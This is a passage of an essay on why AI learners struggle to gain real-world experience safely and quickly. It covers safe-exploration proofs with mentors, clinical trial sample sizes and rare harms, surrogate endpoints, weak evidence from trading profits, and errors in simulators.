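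The guarantee is extremely demanding because it covers far-fetched worlds as well as likely ones. A learner that weighs worlds by their probability can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another either gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, or gives 0 forever. The learner starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward, and it values each step 10% less than the one before. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for sticking with the first. After a failed try at step 100, the learner is about 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward, and it would expect to lose more than it gained by trying again. It's hard to call stopping at that point irrational, even though the learner may be missing something good.

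A learner without resets doesn't need to be perfectly safe, but it does need to become safe quickly. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for training without resets, concludes that such learners inevitably end up in a state they cannot leave if they cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. That is true if the risk stays constant. With a fatal risk of one in a thousand at every step, a learner has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. But if the risk starts at one in a thousand and halves at every step, the risks add up to about 0.2%, and the learner has a 99.8% chance of surviving indefinitely. It has to reduce the risk mostly without having the accident it is learning to avoid.

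### Prior knowledge and mentors

A learner can reduce the risk of an irreversible mistake by starting with some knowledge. If it has good reason to think it is 99% likely to be in World A, it should press the left button. It then expects to lose only 1% of *T*, though it will still lose everything if it is wrong. Some researchers assume that the learner knows in advance which actions cause catastrophe, or that it starts with a completely safe policy and gets regular resets. Kosoy argues that the necessary knowledge already exists for any task people can do, but is difficult to get into the program because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Records of past decisions are one source of it.

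Another way is to give the learner an advisor. Kosoy's learner can hand any decision to the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least some small probability, ε, of choosing an action that is best in the long run.

The program begins with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, one of which is true. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the advisor chooses the action and the program observes. The program keeps updating the probabilities and drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

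Kosoy proved that the program's regret grows more slowly than *H*, the number of steps it has to plan for. Regret grows as *H*^(3/4) and the number of questions as *H*^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a program that plans over 10,000 steps would lose 1,000 steps' worth of reward, or 10%, and ask 10 questions. Over 100 million steps, it would lose a million steps' worth, or 1%, and ask 100 questions. The constants are large, however. Both bounds grow at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 times as many hypotheses would make them at least about 1,000 times as large.

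The proof also requires a finite number of states, so that the program meets the same situations repeatedly, but no two patients are exactly alike. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore allows an unlimited number of situations but assumes that what is safe in one is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot. The learner's score at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these scores is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner can ask a mentor for help, but it has to ask less and less often over time.

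Their first result is that even with a perfectly safe mentor, a learner that asks for help less and less often may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They prove this by dividing the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking about one section gives no information about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the learner can ask 1,000 questions. It can cover at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess in the rest and will be wrong at about 450,000 steps. If the average wrong guess adds a risk of 1 in 40,000, the learner's chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

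The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern from a family that the learner knows in advance and that could be learned in a setting without catastrophes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm that mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's rule and asks whenever a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. As the period grows longer, the algorithm's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps at which it asks both approach zero.

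The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It proves that a learner's total reward can approach its mentor's while the learner asks the mentor fewer and fewer questions, even when errors are irreversible, the number of states is unlimited and there are no resets. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of states.

The guarantee weakens rapidly as situations become more complicated. Let *n* be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, so that a patient described by age, weight and blood pressure has three. The bounds on regret and on questions both grow roughly as

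$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The exponent is 0.75 for one dimension and about 0.95 for ten, which is hardly better than growth in proportion to *T*. The bound on average regret falls tenfold only when *T* becomes 10^(2*n*+2) times as large, a factor of 10,000 for one dimension, a million for two and 10²² for ten. By comparison, AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess contained perhaps 3.5 billion moves, or about 10^9.5. The bound on questions is also weak. For ten dimensions and a million steps it comes to about 530,000, again without constants, which would allow the learner to ask the mentor about more than half of the steps.

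These are upper limits, and a real learner might do much better. Most of the slowness seems to come from the number of different situations rather than from irreversibility, because an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko for environments where every error is recoverable has the same exponent. Plaut and colleagues expect that some initial data would improve their own bound significantly. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which in practice means always recognising an unfamiliar case, and nobody knows how to build a program that does that reliably.

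### Can a learner overtake its mentor?

If the aim is superhuman performance, it matters what these proofs compare the learner with.

| Result | What the mentor has to be like | What the learner's performance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2019) | Never enters a trap; sometimes takes the best action in every state | The best possible |
| Cohen and colleagues (2020) | Safe enough to trust with all the exploring | The mentor's, or better |
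| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Follows a pattern from a known, learnable family | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Follows a pattern from a known, learnable family | The mentor's total reward |

In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, regret is the gap between the learner's performance and the mentor's, and the mentor may be far from perfect. The definition allows the learner to overtake the mentor, but with this algorithm that would happen only by luck. The program receives no rewards and learns only what the mentor would do, so it can't discover that something else works better. With the best surgeon in the world as its mentor, such a program might bring near-best surgery to every hospital, which would be better than most patients get now, but it would not be better than that surgeon.

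Kosoy's learner can outperform its advisor. Suppose that treating a patient takes ten decisions, and that at each one the advisor picks the best option 30% of the time and a safe but inferior one otherwise. The advisor picks the best option all ten times for about 6 patients in a million. The learner can come to do so for nearly every patient, because it sees the rewards and can work out which of the actions the advisor has shown to be safe are best.

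But Kosoy's program can only use actions that the advisor sometimes takes. Unlike AlphaZero, which also tried moves that it rated low, the program would never try a treatment that no advisor would give, even if it was the best one. The proof assumes that the advisor chooses the best action at least occasionally. This assumption fails in a field where nobody has thought of the best action. The result therefore supports superhuman skill at combining known actions, but not superhuman invention.

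Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor and otherwise acts on its own model of the world, so it is not confined to the mentor's actions. It asks the mentor to explore more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. They also report that it did better than a weak mentor in a simple test environment where some errors could not be undone. Nobody could build Mentee exactly, because it considers every world a computer could simulate.

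They also explain why they want the mentor to act, rather than only veto the learner's plans. People may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise it as dangerous. A veto would then fail where it matters most, when a learner that has surpassed its mentor proposes something the mentor doesn't understand.

### Who bears the harm

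Heaven or Hell has one learner, one environment and one attempt. Real cases differ in how much is left after a disaster, which affects how much of the theorem applies.

Some mistakes end the learner's own run. A fund that loses all its capital, for example, has to stop trading. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, model this as an investor who repeatedly chooses between securities with unknown returns and must stop when the budget *B* runs out. They prove that no policy can guarantee low average regret if *B* is small compared with the number of rounds. Even the best strategy can fail. If each bet wins or loses one unit and the best strategy wins 55% of the time, an investor who uses it from the first bet still eventually goes broke with probability (0.45/0.55)^*B*, which is 13% for a budget of 10 units. An investor who has to find that strategy first must risk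 some of the same 10 units on worse ones.

With a budget of 50 units, the same risk is about 1 in 23,000. If the budget is larger than the number of rounds, ruin is impossible and the problem becomes ordinary trial and error. The risk depends on the budget relative to the size of each bet, so the fund can make itself much safer by betting a tenth as much each time, although it will then earn less. Riou and colleagues add that the investor should favour options that look good early on, instead of testing everything first as a learner without a budget constraint would.

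The ruin is also final only for that fund. Its owners can raise new money, and other traders can learn from what happened. A company that develops trading programs could run a hundred of them with separate budgets and keep the survivors, as long as it allowed for some having survived by luck. The theorem holds in a milder form for a single fund but hardly matters for the industry.

**Harm to one subject among many.** When a drug kills a patient, the doctor survives and so does the knowledge. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) contains a formal counterpart, in which a fatal action ends one episode with no reward and the next episode starts afresh. If the learner has to find a safe action among *d* − 1 unknown ones, its regret in the worst case is at least

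$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\, d-1\}$$

where *H* is now the reward from one complete episode and *T* is the number of episodes. With 20 options, the learner must expect to lose at least 5 episodes. If one option is safe and the others always kill, it never needs to lose more than 19, because it can try each option once. Neither figure grows after that, so over 1,000 patients the unavoidable loss is half of one per cent, and over a million it is negligible.

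So, mathematically, a learner could find the safe treatment by sacrificing up to 19 people. That would be unethical, and an ethics committee can set a limit. Riou and colleagues also apply their model to drug trials, where *B* is the total harm at which the committee stops the trial. They want *B* to be far smaller than the number of patients who could benefit, and their negative result holds in that case. A trial may therefore stop because a good drug had unlucky results with its first few patients. Other researchers can test the drug again, though they may find it hard to get permission, whereas a bankrupt fund can't restart itself.

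In practice, laboratory work and experience with similar drugs give doctors reasons to favor some of the 20 pills before any patient takes one. (When people respond differently to a drug, the number of patients a trial needs is a matter of noise, not irreversibility.) Irreversible mistakes are worse when harm takes years to appear. Millions of people may take a drug before anyone knows that it damages the heart after a decade, leaving no large group of unharmed patients to benefit from the discovery.

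Some systems exist in only one copy. A country has one economy and can fight a particular war only once, so a learner cannot make up for a disaster in a later episode, or run a hundred copies and keep the survivors. The theorem applies in full here to anyone who starts without knowledge. Mentors are also hard to find. No living general has commanded an invasion of Taiwan, the task in Timothy B. Lee's example. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

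A human planner can't practice with real invasions either, so the theorem gives neither the human nor the AI an advantage. An AI could still plan better than any general if past wars and exercises leave enough room for improvement, but nobody would find that out by letting it try repeatedly.

Sometimes people can split a large gamble into small, reversible steps. A central bank unsure about interest rates can raise them by a quarter of a point, watch what happens and lower them again, although some of the firms that fail in the meantime won't reopen. Cohen and colleagues list similar methods for machines, such as taking only actions that will probably allow a return to the current state. This approach works better for interest rates than for landing an army, which is harder to do in reversible steps. A learner that always keeps its way back open will also never find out whether an irreversible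 action would have led to a far better outcome.

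## Trials that are slow, few and noisy

Even when a mistake does no lasting harm and the learner can try again, it may learn very little from each trial. For example, some patients recover on a useless drug and others die on a good one. Because a single outcome is then mostly luck, a learner needs many outcomes to tell which of two treatments is better. The number depends on the size of the difference and the amount of luck, so it is the same for an AI as for a human researcher who runs the same comparison. Choosing experiments well can reduce how many comparisons a learner has to make, but each comparison still requires many outcomes.

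### The price of one comparison

Suppose 10% of patients with some illness die within a year on the standard drug and 9% die on a new one. In a trial that gave each drug to 1,000 patients, the expected number of deaths would be 100 on the standard drug and 90 on the new one. But chance typically shifts the difference by about 13 deaths in either direction, so in roughly one such trial in five, more patients would die on the better drug.

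Researchers choose the size of a trial by deciding how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when the drugs are equally good, and they want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call the trial's power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of patients in each group, or arm:

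$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates and *p̄* is their average. The two *z* values are 1.96 for the 5% convention and 0.842 for 80% power. The numerator, which reflects chance variation, is about 1.35, and the denominator is 0.01², or 0.0001. The trial therefore needs about 13,500 patients per arm, or 27,000 in all. The expected death counts are 1,350 on the old drug and 1,215 on the new one, a gap of 135, and chance typically shifts that gap by about 48.

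In a trial that measures survival, almost all the information comes from the patients who die. A trial of 1,000 patients in which 50 die is only about as sensitive as a trial of 100 patients in which 50 die (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1976, *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*). As treatment improves and fewer patients die, further improvements therefore become harder to detect. If treatment had already cut the death rate to 1%, a trial would need about 148,000 patients per arm to show that a new drug cut it to 0.9%.

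A learner doesn't have to prove every step to this standard. AlphaZero acted on weak evidence from each game and used later games to correct its errors. It could do this because it played 44 million games of chess. The same number of patients would be enough for about 1,600 comparisons of a 10% death rate with a 9% one.

### Harms too rare to see

Safety can take even more people than effectiveness. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in one person in 10,000, and that nobody in the trial would otherwise get it. A trial of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of seeing no case at all. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, researchers need a number *n* for which

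$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of the *n* people in a trial suffers some harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 people without a single case. One case among them would not be enough to show that the harm is more common than that.

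RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, carried a risk of about this size. The United States licensed it in 1998. Doctors then saw extra cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, about one for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. The maker withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review of the field, the trials before licensing had been too small to show the risk, and new vaccines took another eight years to reach the market.

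Merck tested its rotavirus vaccine in a four-year trial with about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Some infants get intussusception without any vaccine, so the researchers could not simply check that there were no cases. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how they planned the trial. They expected only eight cases among 60,000 infants in the weeks after vaccination. If those cases were split evenly between the vaccine and placebo groups, the trial could rule out a tenfold increase in risk but not a fivefold one.

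The design partly made up for this by focusing on the days right after each dose, when most of RotaShield's extra cases had occurred. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered an early stop 85% to 91% of the time. A harm spread over a year would have been much harder to detect. A better vaccine designer, human or machine, might have produced a safer vaccine, but regulators would still have wanted evidence that it was safer.

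### A drug that probably works still needs a trial

This distinction is central to geneticist Ruxandra Teslo's critique of Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could shorten trials to about a year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, separates the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, and AI may well raise that share by designing better drugs. The duration depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the body to respond, and a better drug doesn't speed up any of these.

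She also distinguishes trials run to learn from trials run to validate. Early trials, with few patients, show researchers how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease reacts, so they can change the drug or the dose and try again. Large Phase III trials, the last stage before approval, mainly check whether the drug works and is safe. A learner therefore gets most of its useful feedback from early trials. An AI trained mostly on cells in dishes and animals needs more data from early human trials before it can predict trial results with near certainty, so it can't yet make the large trials a formality.

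Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause, is a good test of Teslo's argument because researchers can already predict fairly well which drugs will work. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they respond to drugs in much the same way. By her figures, 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, against about 57.8% across all diseases. At those rates, companies would have to run about 12 osteoporosis trials to get ten successes, compared with about 17 trials across all diseases.

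But each of those 12 trials is very large, because few patients break a bone in any given year, and whether they do depends on falls, age and other illnesses as well as bone strength. A Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Teslo counts only two drugs left in late-stage development. Good predictions have reduced the number of failed trials but have not made successful ones quicker.

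A good animal model can also miss a serious side effect. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a study from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that Merck tested the osteoporosis drug odanacatib in more than 16,000 women over a 12-year program. The drug met its targets for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis showed a higher risk of stroke. Rats without ovaries are a model of bone loss, and there was no reason to expect them to reveal the stroke risk.

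Part of the delay comes from regulation. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified. People in the industry told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. A government could remove this part of the delay by changing its rules, but it couldn't shorten the wait for outcomes such as bone fractures.

### Measuring something sooner

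A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. A clinical endpoint matters directly to the patient, such as a fracture, a stroke or death. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier marker used in its place because it predicts the outcome. For example, drug companies only have to show that a new blood pressure drug lowers blood pressure, not that it prevents heart attacks. For diabetes they can use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels. An osteoporosis researcher quoted in Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) complained that his field was "the outlier".

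Surrogate outcomes such as blood pressure make trials smaller as well as shorter, because every patient supplies a measurement, whereas only a few have a stroke. Hickey and colleagues work through an invented trial of watermelon extract for high blood pressure. If the extract lowers pressure by 7 points and patients typically differ by 10, the sample-size formula for comparing averages gives 33 patients per arm, and the trial can measure them after six weeks.

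A treatment may improve the marker without improving the outcome. In the 1990s, a trial found that fluoride made bones denser but did not reduce fractures. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making it more brittle as well as denser. For about three decades afterwards, American regulators wanted evidence of fewer fractures, not just denser bones. IFP considers fluoride an exceptional case, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work through the body's own process of breaking down and rebuilding bone. But a search-based learner that scored drugs by bone density alone would have rated fluoride highly.

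To trust a surrogate, researchers need trials that measured both the marker and the real outcome. In 2013, a group of academics started to collect such trials for bone density. They eventually pooled the records of more than 150,000 participants in 50 randomized trials and compared how much each treatment raised bone density with how much it reduced fractures. For spine fractures, and for fractures elsewhere taken together, at least one measure of density accounted for more than 65% of the variation in benefit between treatments (an *R*² above 0.65). Regulators have long accepted blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke, with an *R*² of 0.58. Hip fractures were rarer, and their link to bone density was less certain.

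The project took 12 years on a budget of about $2 million, even though doctors had measured bone density routinely since the 1980s and all the data already existed. Much of the time went on finding datasets and negotiating with the companies that owned them, and the regulatory review took years more. AI might speed up some of the analysis, but it could not have replaced the 50 trials, which depended on waiting for participants to break bones.

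On 19 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted bone density at the hip as a surrogate for fractures in trials of women with osteoporosis after menopause. In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) drew thousands of small simulated trials from the data of real ones. They found that conclusions from bone density generally agreed with the original fracture results once a trial had about 500 participants, which is at least a twentyfold reduction in trial size.

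The effect on time is much smaller. IFP expected trials of less than 18 months, but the FDA requires the change in bone density at 24 months. The FDA says the old fracture trials took two to five years, so the new trials may be up to three years shorter, or no shorter at all.

The approval also rests on the kinds of drug in the old trials. If an AI invented a drug that strengthened bone in an entirely new way, those trials would be weaker evidence that density predicts fractures, and researchers might have to count fractures again. This puts search-based learners at a disadvantage in finding options that nobody has tried, which might otherwise be their greatest strength.

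The wait for an endpoint also affects where companies invest. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA bases about 92% of blood cancer approvals on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. AI-designed drugs may therefore go first to diseases with quick endpoints. If so, diseases with slow endpoints will supply less data for the next generation of models.

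### Why profits are weak evidence

A trader usually learns the result of a trade quickly and exactly, but it is very hard to tell whether the result came from skill. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio. This is its average yearly return above that of a safe asset such as Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, which measures how much it varies from year to year. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and will still do worse than Treasury bills in about three years out of ten.

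Over *T* years, the swings partly cancel out, and the uncertainty in the average shrinks to 10% divided by √*T*. To pass the usual 5% test, the average has to be 1.96 times this uncertainty, which for a Sharpe ratio *S* takes

$$T = \left(\frac{1.96}{S}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 15 \text{ years}$$

Even after 15 years, the strategy has only a 50% chance of passing, because slightly below-average luck would make it fail. Reaching the drug trial's 80% power would take about 31 years. Using daily returns doesn't help, because each day contains so little signal that the trader needs about 3,900 trading days, which is again about 15 years.

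Making more independent bets helps. Suppose a program wins 51% of its bets, and each win is as large as each loss. It needs about 9,600 bets for an even chance of showing that it is better than guessing. A firm that makes 1,000 bets a day would reach that number in two weeks, while an investor who makes one a month would need 800 years. Trial and error is therefore much more promising in high-speed trading than in long-term investment. The bets have to be independent, though, and a thousand positions that all gain when interest rates fall are closer to one bet.

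Searching through many strategies makes luck harder to rule out. If a learner tests 1,000 worthless strategies over the same 15 years, the best of them will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 and look better than the strategy with a real ratio of 0.5. A standard of evidence strict enough for 1,000 candidates would raise the 15 years to about 66. In chess, AlphaZero could get more evidence without such a wait by playing a promising move another thousand times.

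Few strategies last that long anyway. Companies, laws and interest rates change, and a method that worked when inflation was low may fail when inflation is high. Rivals copy a profitable method until the profit disappears. The trader's own orders also move prices, so a strategy that worked with $1 million may lose money with $1 billion. If an advantage with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 disappears after five years, the trader has only about a one in five chance of proving by then that it existed.

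### Breaking many things at once

Engineers often destroy what they test, but they have ways around the problem that doctors and traders lack. If they only count successes and failures, the rule of three still applies, so thirty rocket launches without a failure show only that the risk of failure is below about 10%. Designers usually want to change a rocket before it has flown many more times than that.

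But engineers can measure more than success or failure. Suppose a bracket has to hold 7.5 kilonewtons, about the weight of a small car. An engineer pulls 20 brackets until they snap, and they break at 10 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The required load is then five standard deviations below the average. If breaking forces follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about one bracket in 3.5 million would be that weak. Showing this by counting survivors would take about 10 million brackets. The estimate depends on the curve, though, and 20 samples can't show whether an occasional bracket has a hidden crack. Breaking force plays a role similar to blood pressure in a drug trial.

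Engineers can also break the 20 brackets at the same time, and they can often speed up wear. Someone who opens a car door 20 times a day opens it 73,000 times in ten years. A machine that opens it every five seconds does the same in just over four days. Speeding up wear works less well for rust or for plastics that turn brittle with age, and breaking dozens of complete rockets would be too expensive. So engineers come closer to AlphaZero's conditions when they test parts than when they test whole machines.

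Laboratory biology has some of the same advantages. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports that robots can run experiments on hundreds of tissue samples in parallel, but measuring a cell's contents kills it, so nobody can watch the same cell change over time. Experiments on whole animals are harder to run in large numbers. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan.

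### What a better candidate changes

A search-based learner might avoid many of these difficulties by finding treatments with much larger effects. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so testing a drug that prevents twice as many deaths takes about a quarter as many patients. The table applies the formula to drugs that reduce a 10% death rate by different amounts, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power.

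| Death rate on the new drug | Patients per arm | Deaths expected in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | about 13,500 | about 2,600 |
| 8% | about 3,200 | about 580 |
| 5% | about 430 | about 65 |
| 2% | about 140 | about 16 |

*Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates the third case using repeat operations after ankle fractures instead of deaths, and gets 433 patients per arm. This is about 31 times fewer than 13,500. The reduction is slightly more than the 25-fold expected from a difference five times as large, because outcomes also vary less by chance when fewer patients die.

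Peto and colleagues wrote in 1976 that doctors very rarely devised treatments that prevent a third of all deaths. If AI systems found such treatments regularly, trials could be far smaller, and more of them could run on the same budget. Small effects would still need trials as large as before. A learner that improved a treatment by many small steps, as AlphaZero improved its play, would need a trial of the size in the first row for each step. The rule of three doesn't depend on how well the drug works, so 430 patients per arm would still be too few to reliably detect a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

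A large effect can also save time when the outcome is rare but not slow to appear. If 13,500 patients took a drug that halved the death rate from the first day, and another 13,500 took the old drug, the trial would reach the 65 deaths it needs in less than two weeks. Researchers sometimes stop trials early when the benefit is overwhelming.

Adding patients can't shorten a trial when the effect itself takes years to develop. A trial that began in 2004 compared two ways of bypassing blocked heart arteries, using either one artery from the chest wall or two. Surgeons wanted to know how many patients would be alive after ten years, and they could not have found that out in 2005 by enrolling more patients. Teslo's extreme case is ageing. Someone who starts taking an anti-ageing drug at 50 will be almost the same at 51 as someone who doesn't, so a one-year trial would find very little difference,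 even if the drug eventually added decades of healthy life.

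## Practising in a simulator instead

With an accurate simulator of the human body, a learner could test an anti-ageing drug over decades of simulated life in an afternoon, then start again with a different drug. It would hardly matter that real trials are slow, noisy and sometimes fatal, because the learner could get nearly all its practice in simulation. This is the most direct reply to premise 3, the claim that nothing else supplies what AlphaZero got from its games.

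### Physics as the rules of the game

Isaac King, the reader who told Timothy B. Lee that a program could treat the laws of physics like the rules of chess, gave his reasons in a comment in Understanding AI. The world has vastly more possible moves than chess, but chess already has too many for any computer to check. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are nearly three quadrillion ways to play the next ten. Chess programs ignore most of them, and King thinks real-world problems differ from chess only in size. He doesn't see hidden information as a barrier either, since a planner can assign a probability to each thing an opponent might do and choose the move with the best average result.

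The simulator would not have to follow every atom. One comment in the same discussion accepts that no computer could simulate a person directly from the laws of physics, and proposes a neural network trained on the results of many physics and chemistry experiments to predict new ones. Another comment points out that engineers simulate skyscrapers rather than build them by trial and error, and the first one stands even when the design is new. The commenter asks why, if more data can reduce the number of prototypes from ten to one, it couldn't reduce the number to zero.

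Lee notes that every simulator omits some details. Its builders have to decide which details of a rocket launch don't matter, and to do that correctly they need to know how real rockets fail. Fuel may slosh about in a tank and push the rocket off course, or a buyer may order a part that can't stand the temperature. Engineers who knew about either problem could build it into a simulator, but they could also simply avoid it in the real rocket. The failures that matter most are the ones nobody has foreseen, and the simulator's builders will miss those too.

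A simulator also needs to start from the right facts. In Lee's example of an invasion of Taiwan, the planner would have to know where the defenders' troops are, what secret weapons they have and how good their morale is, none of which can be worked out from the laws of physics. A stock market simulator would also have to predict how other traders react.

Lee uses Waymo, the driverless taxi company, to show how simulated and real experience depend on each other. By 2021 its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, and the company used the real miles to check and correct the simulator. When Lee wrote, the cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but they had trouble following directions from police officers and did not carry passengers on freeways without a safety driver. In November 2025, Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the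 public in parts of California and Arizona. So simulation combined with a lot of real driving has achieved more than Lee's examples suggested.

The skyscraper is a weaker example than it seems. Engineers have records of thousands of earlier buildings and laboratory tests of steel and concrete, and building codes make them use beams stronger than their calculations require, in case the calculations are wrong. A search-based learner looking for the cheapest building that stands up in the simulator would remove this margin, because there the extra strength adds cost and no benefit.

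The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a reply to Lee's second article in Understanding AI, a commenter who appears to be King accepts that even a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulations, and says the disagreement is over how much better those simulations could be than human ones. The dispute is then about how accurate a simulator has to be and how much real data it takes to make it that accurate.

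### How a small error spreads

The simulation gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real environment behave. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the loss in performance this gap can cause.

Suppose that a learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and that each step counts a little less than the one before, by a factor γ called the discount. With γ = 0.99, the most that any policy can earn is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. The simulator gives the right rewards but slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. In every situation, at most a share ε of the probability is in the wrong place. If a drug really causes a bleed on 0.3% of days and the simulator has 0.2%, then ε is 0.001. Let *V* be what a policy π would earn in reality and *V̂* what it earns in the simulator. The lemma is

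$$\left|V^{\pi} - \hat{V}^{\pi}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.00099 divided by 0.0001, or 9.9. A policy that scores 80 in the simulator could therefore score anywhere from about 70 to 90 in reality, even though the simulator is 99.9% right at each step. The formula contains a square because roughly 100 steps matter to the learner, and a wrong turn by the simulator at any of them can change the score by up to 100 points. The error can therefore reach about 100 × 0.001 × 100 = 10.

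*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this slightly overstates the damage, because it counts some wrong turns more than once. The paper's limit for the same numbers is 9.0. In its example, a real machine works forever and earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. The simulated machine has a 0.1% chance of breaking permanently at each step, and it earns 91 on average. The difference exactly matches the paper's limit, so no general guarantee can be tighter.

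A learner that chooses its policy inside the simulator can lose twice as much, up to 18 points in this example, because the simulator may overrate the policy the learner picks and underrate the one that is actually best.

Simulator errors matter much more when the learner looks further ahead. If γ is 0.999, about 1,000 steps matter and the highest possible total is 1,000. With the same 0.1% error per step, Lobel and Parr's limit is 500, or half that total. Planning ten times as far ahead with the same confidence requires a simulator whose errors are about a tenth as large. AlphaZero could plan to the end of a game because its simulator had no errors (ε = 0).

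These are worst cases, and many errors don't matter. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background of a scene. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but gives every policy the right score. This partly answers Lee, because a simulator can leave out almost everything and still be useful for one task, though somebody still has to find out what it can safely leave out.

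### Search finds the mistakes

A strong learner tends to choose designs that the simulator overrates, because the best score out of many is usually too high, as with the 1,000 worthless trading strategies. If a simulator's scores for an engine part are typically 5 points off in either direction, the highest-scoring of ten equally good designs will look about 8 points better than it is, the highest of a thousand about 16 and the highest of a million about 24. More search leads to better moves in chess, but in an inaccurate simulator it also selects for the simulator's mistakes, so beyond some point extra computing mostly makes the winning score less trustworthy.

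Learning step by step makes the problem worse. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator may be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong in one crucial situation, which the learner can visit repeatedly. For example, if a simulator wrongly gives a walking robot a little speed whenever its foot slips, training would produce a robot that slips at every step, which scores very high in the simulator but falls over in reality.

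One way to reduce the mismatch between simulator and reality is to randomise the simulator, so that friction, weight and sensor noise change from one practice run to the next. A trick that works only at one exact value of friction then fails in most runs, so the learner has to find a policy that works across the whole range. That policy performs somewhat worse than one specialised for the real value.

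A learner can also fit several simulators to the same data and compare their predictions. Where the predictions differ, the data probably don't settle what would happen, so the learner can lower the score of any policy that leads there. This pessimism protects against false discoveries, but it also penalises real ones, because the predictions differ most for things nobody has tried.

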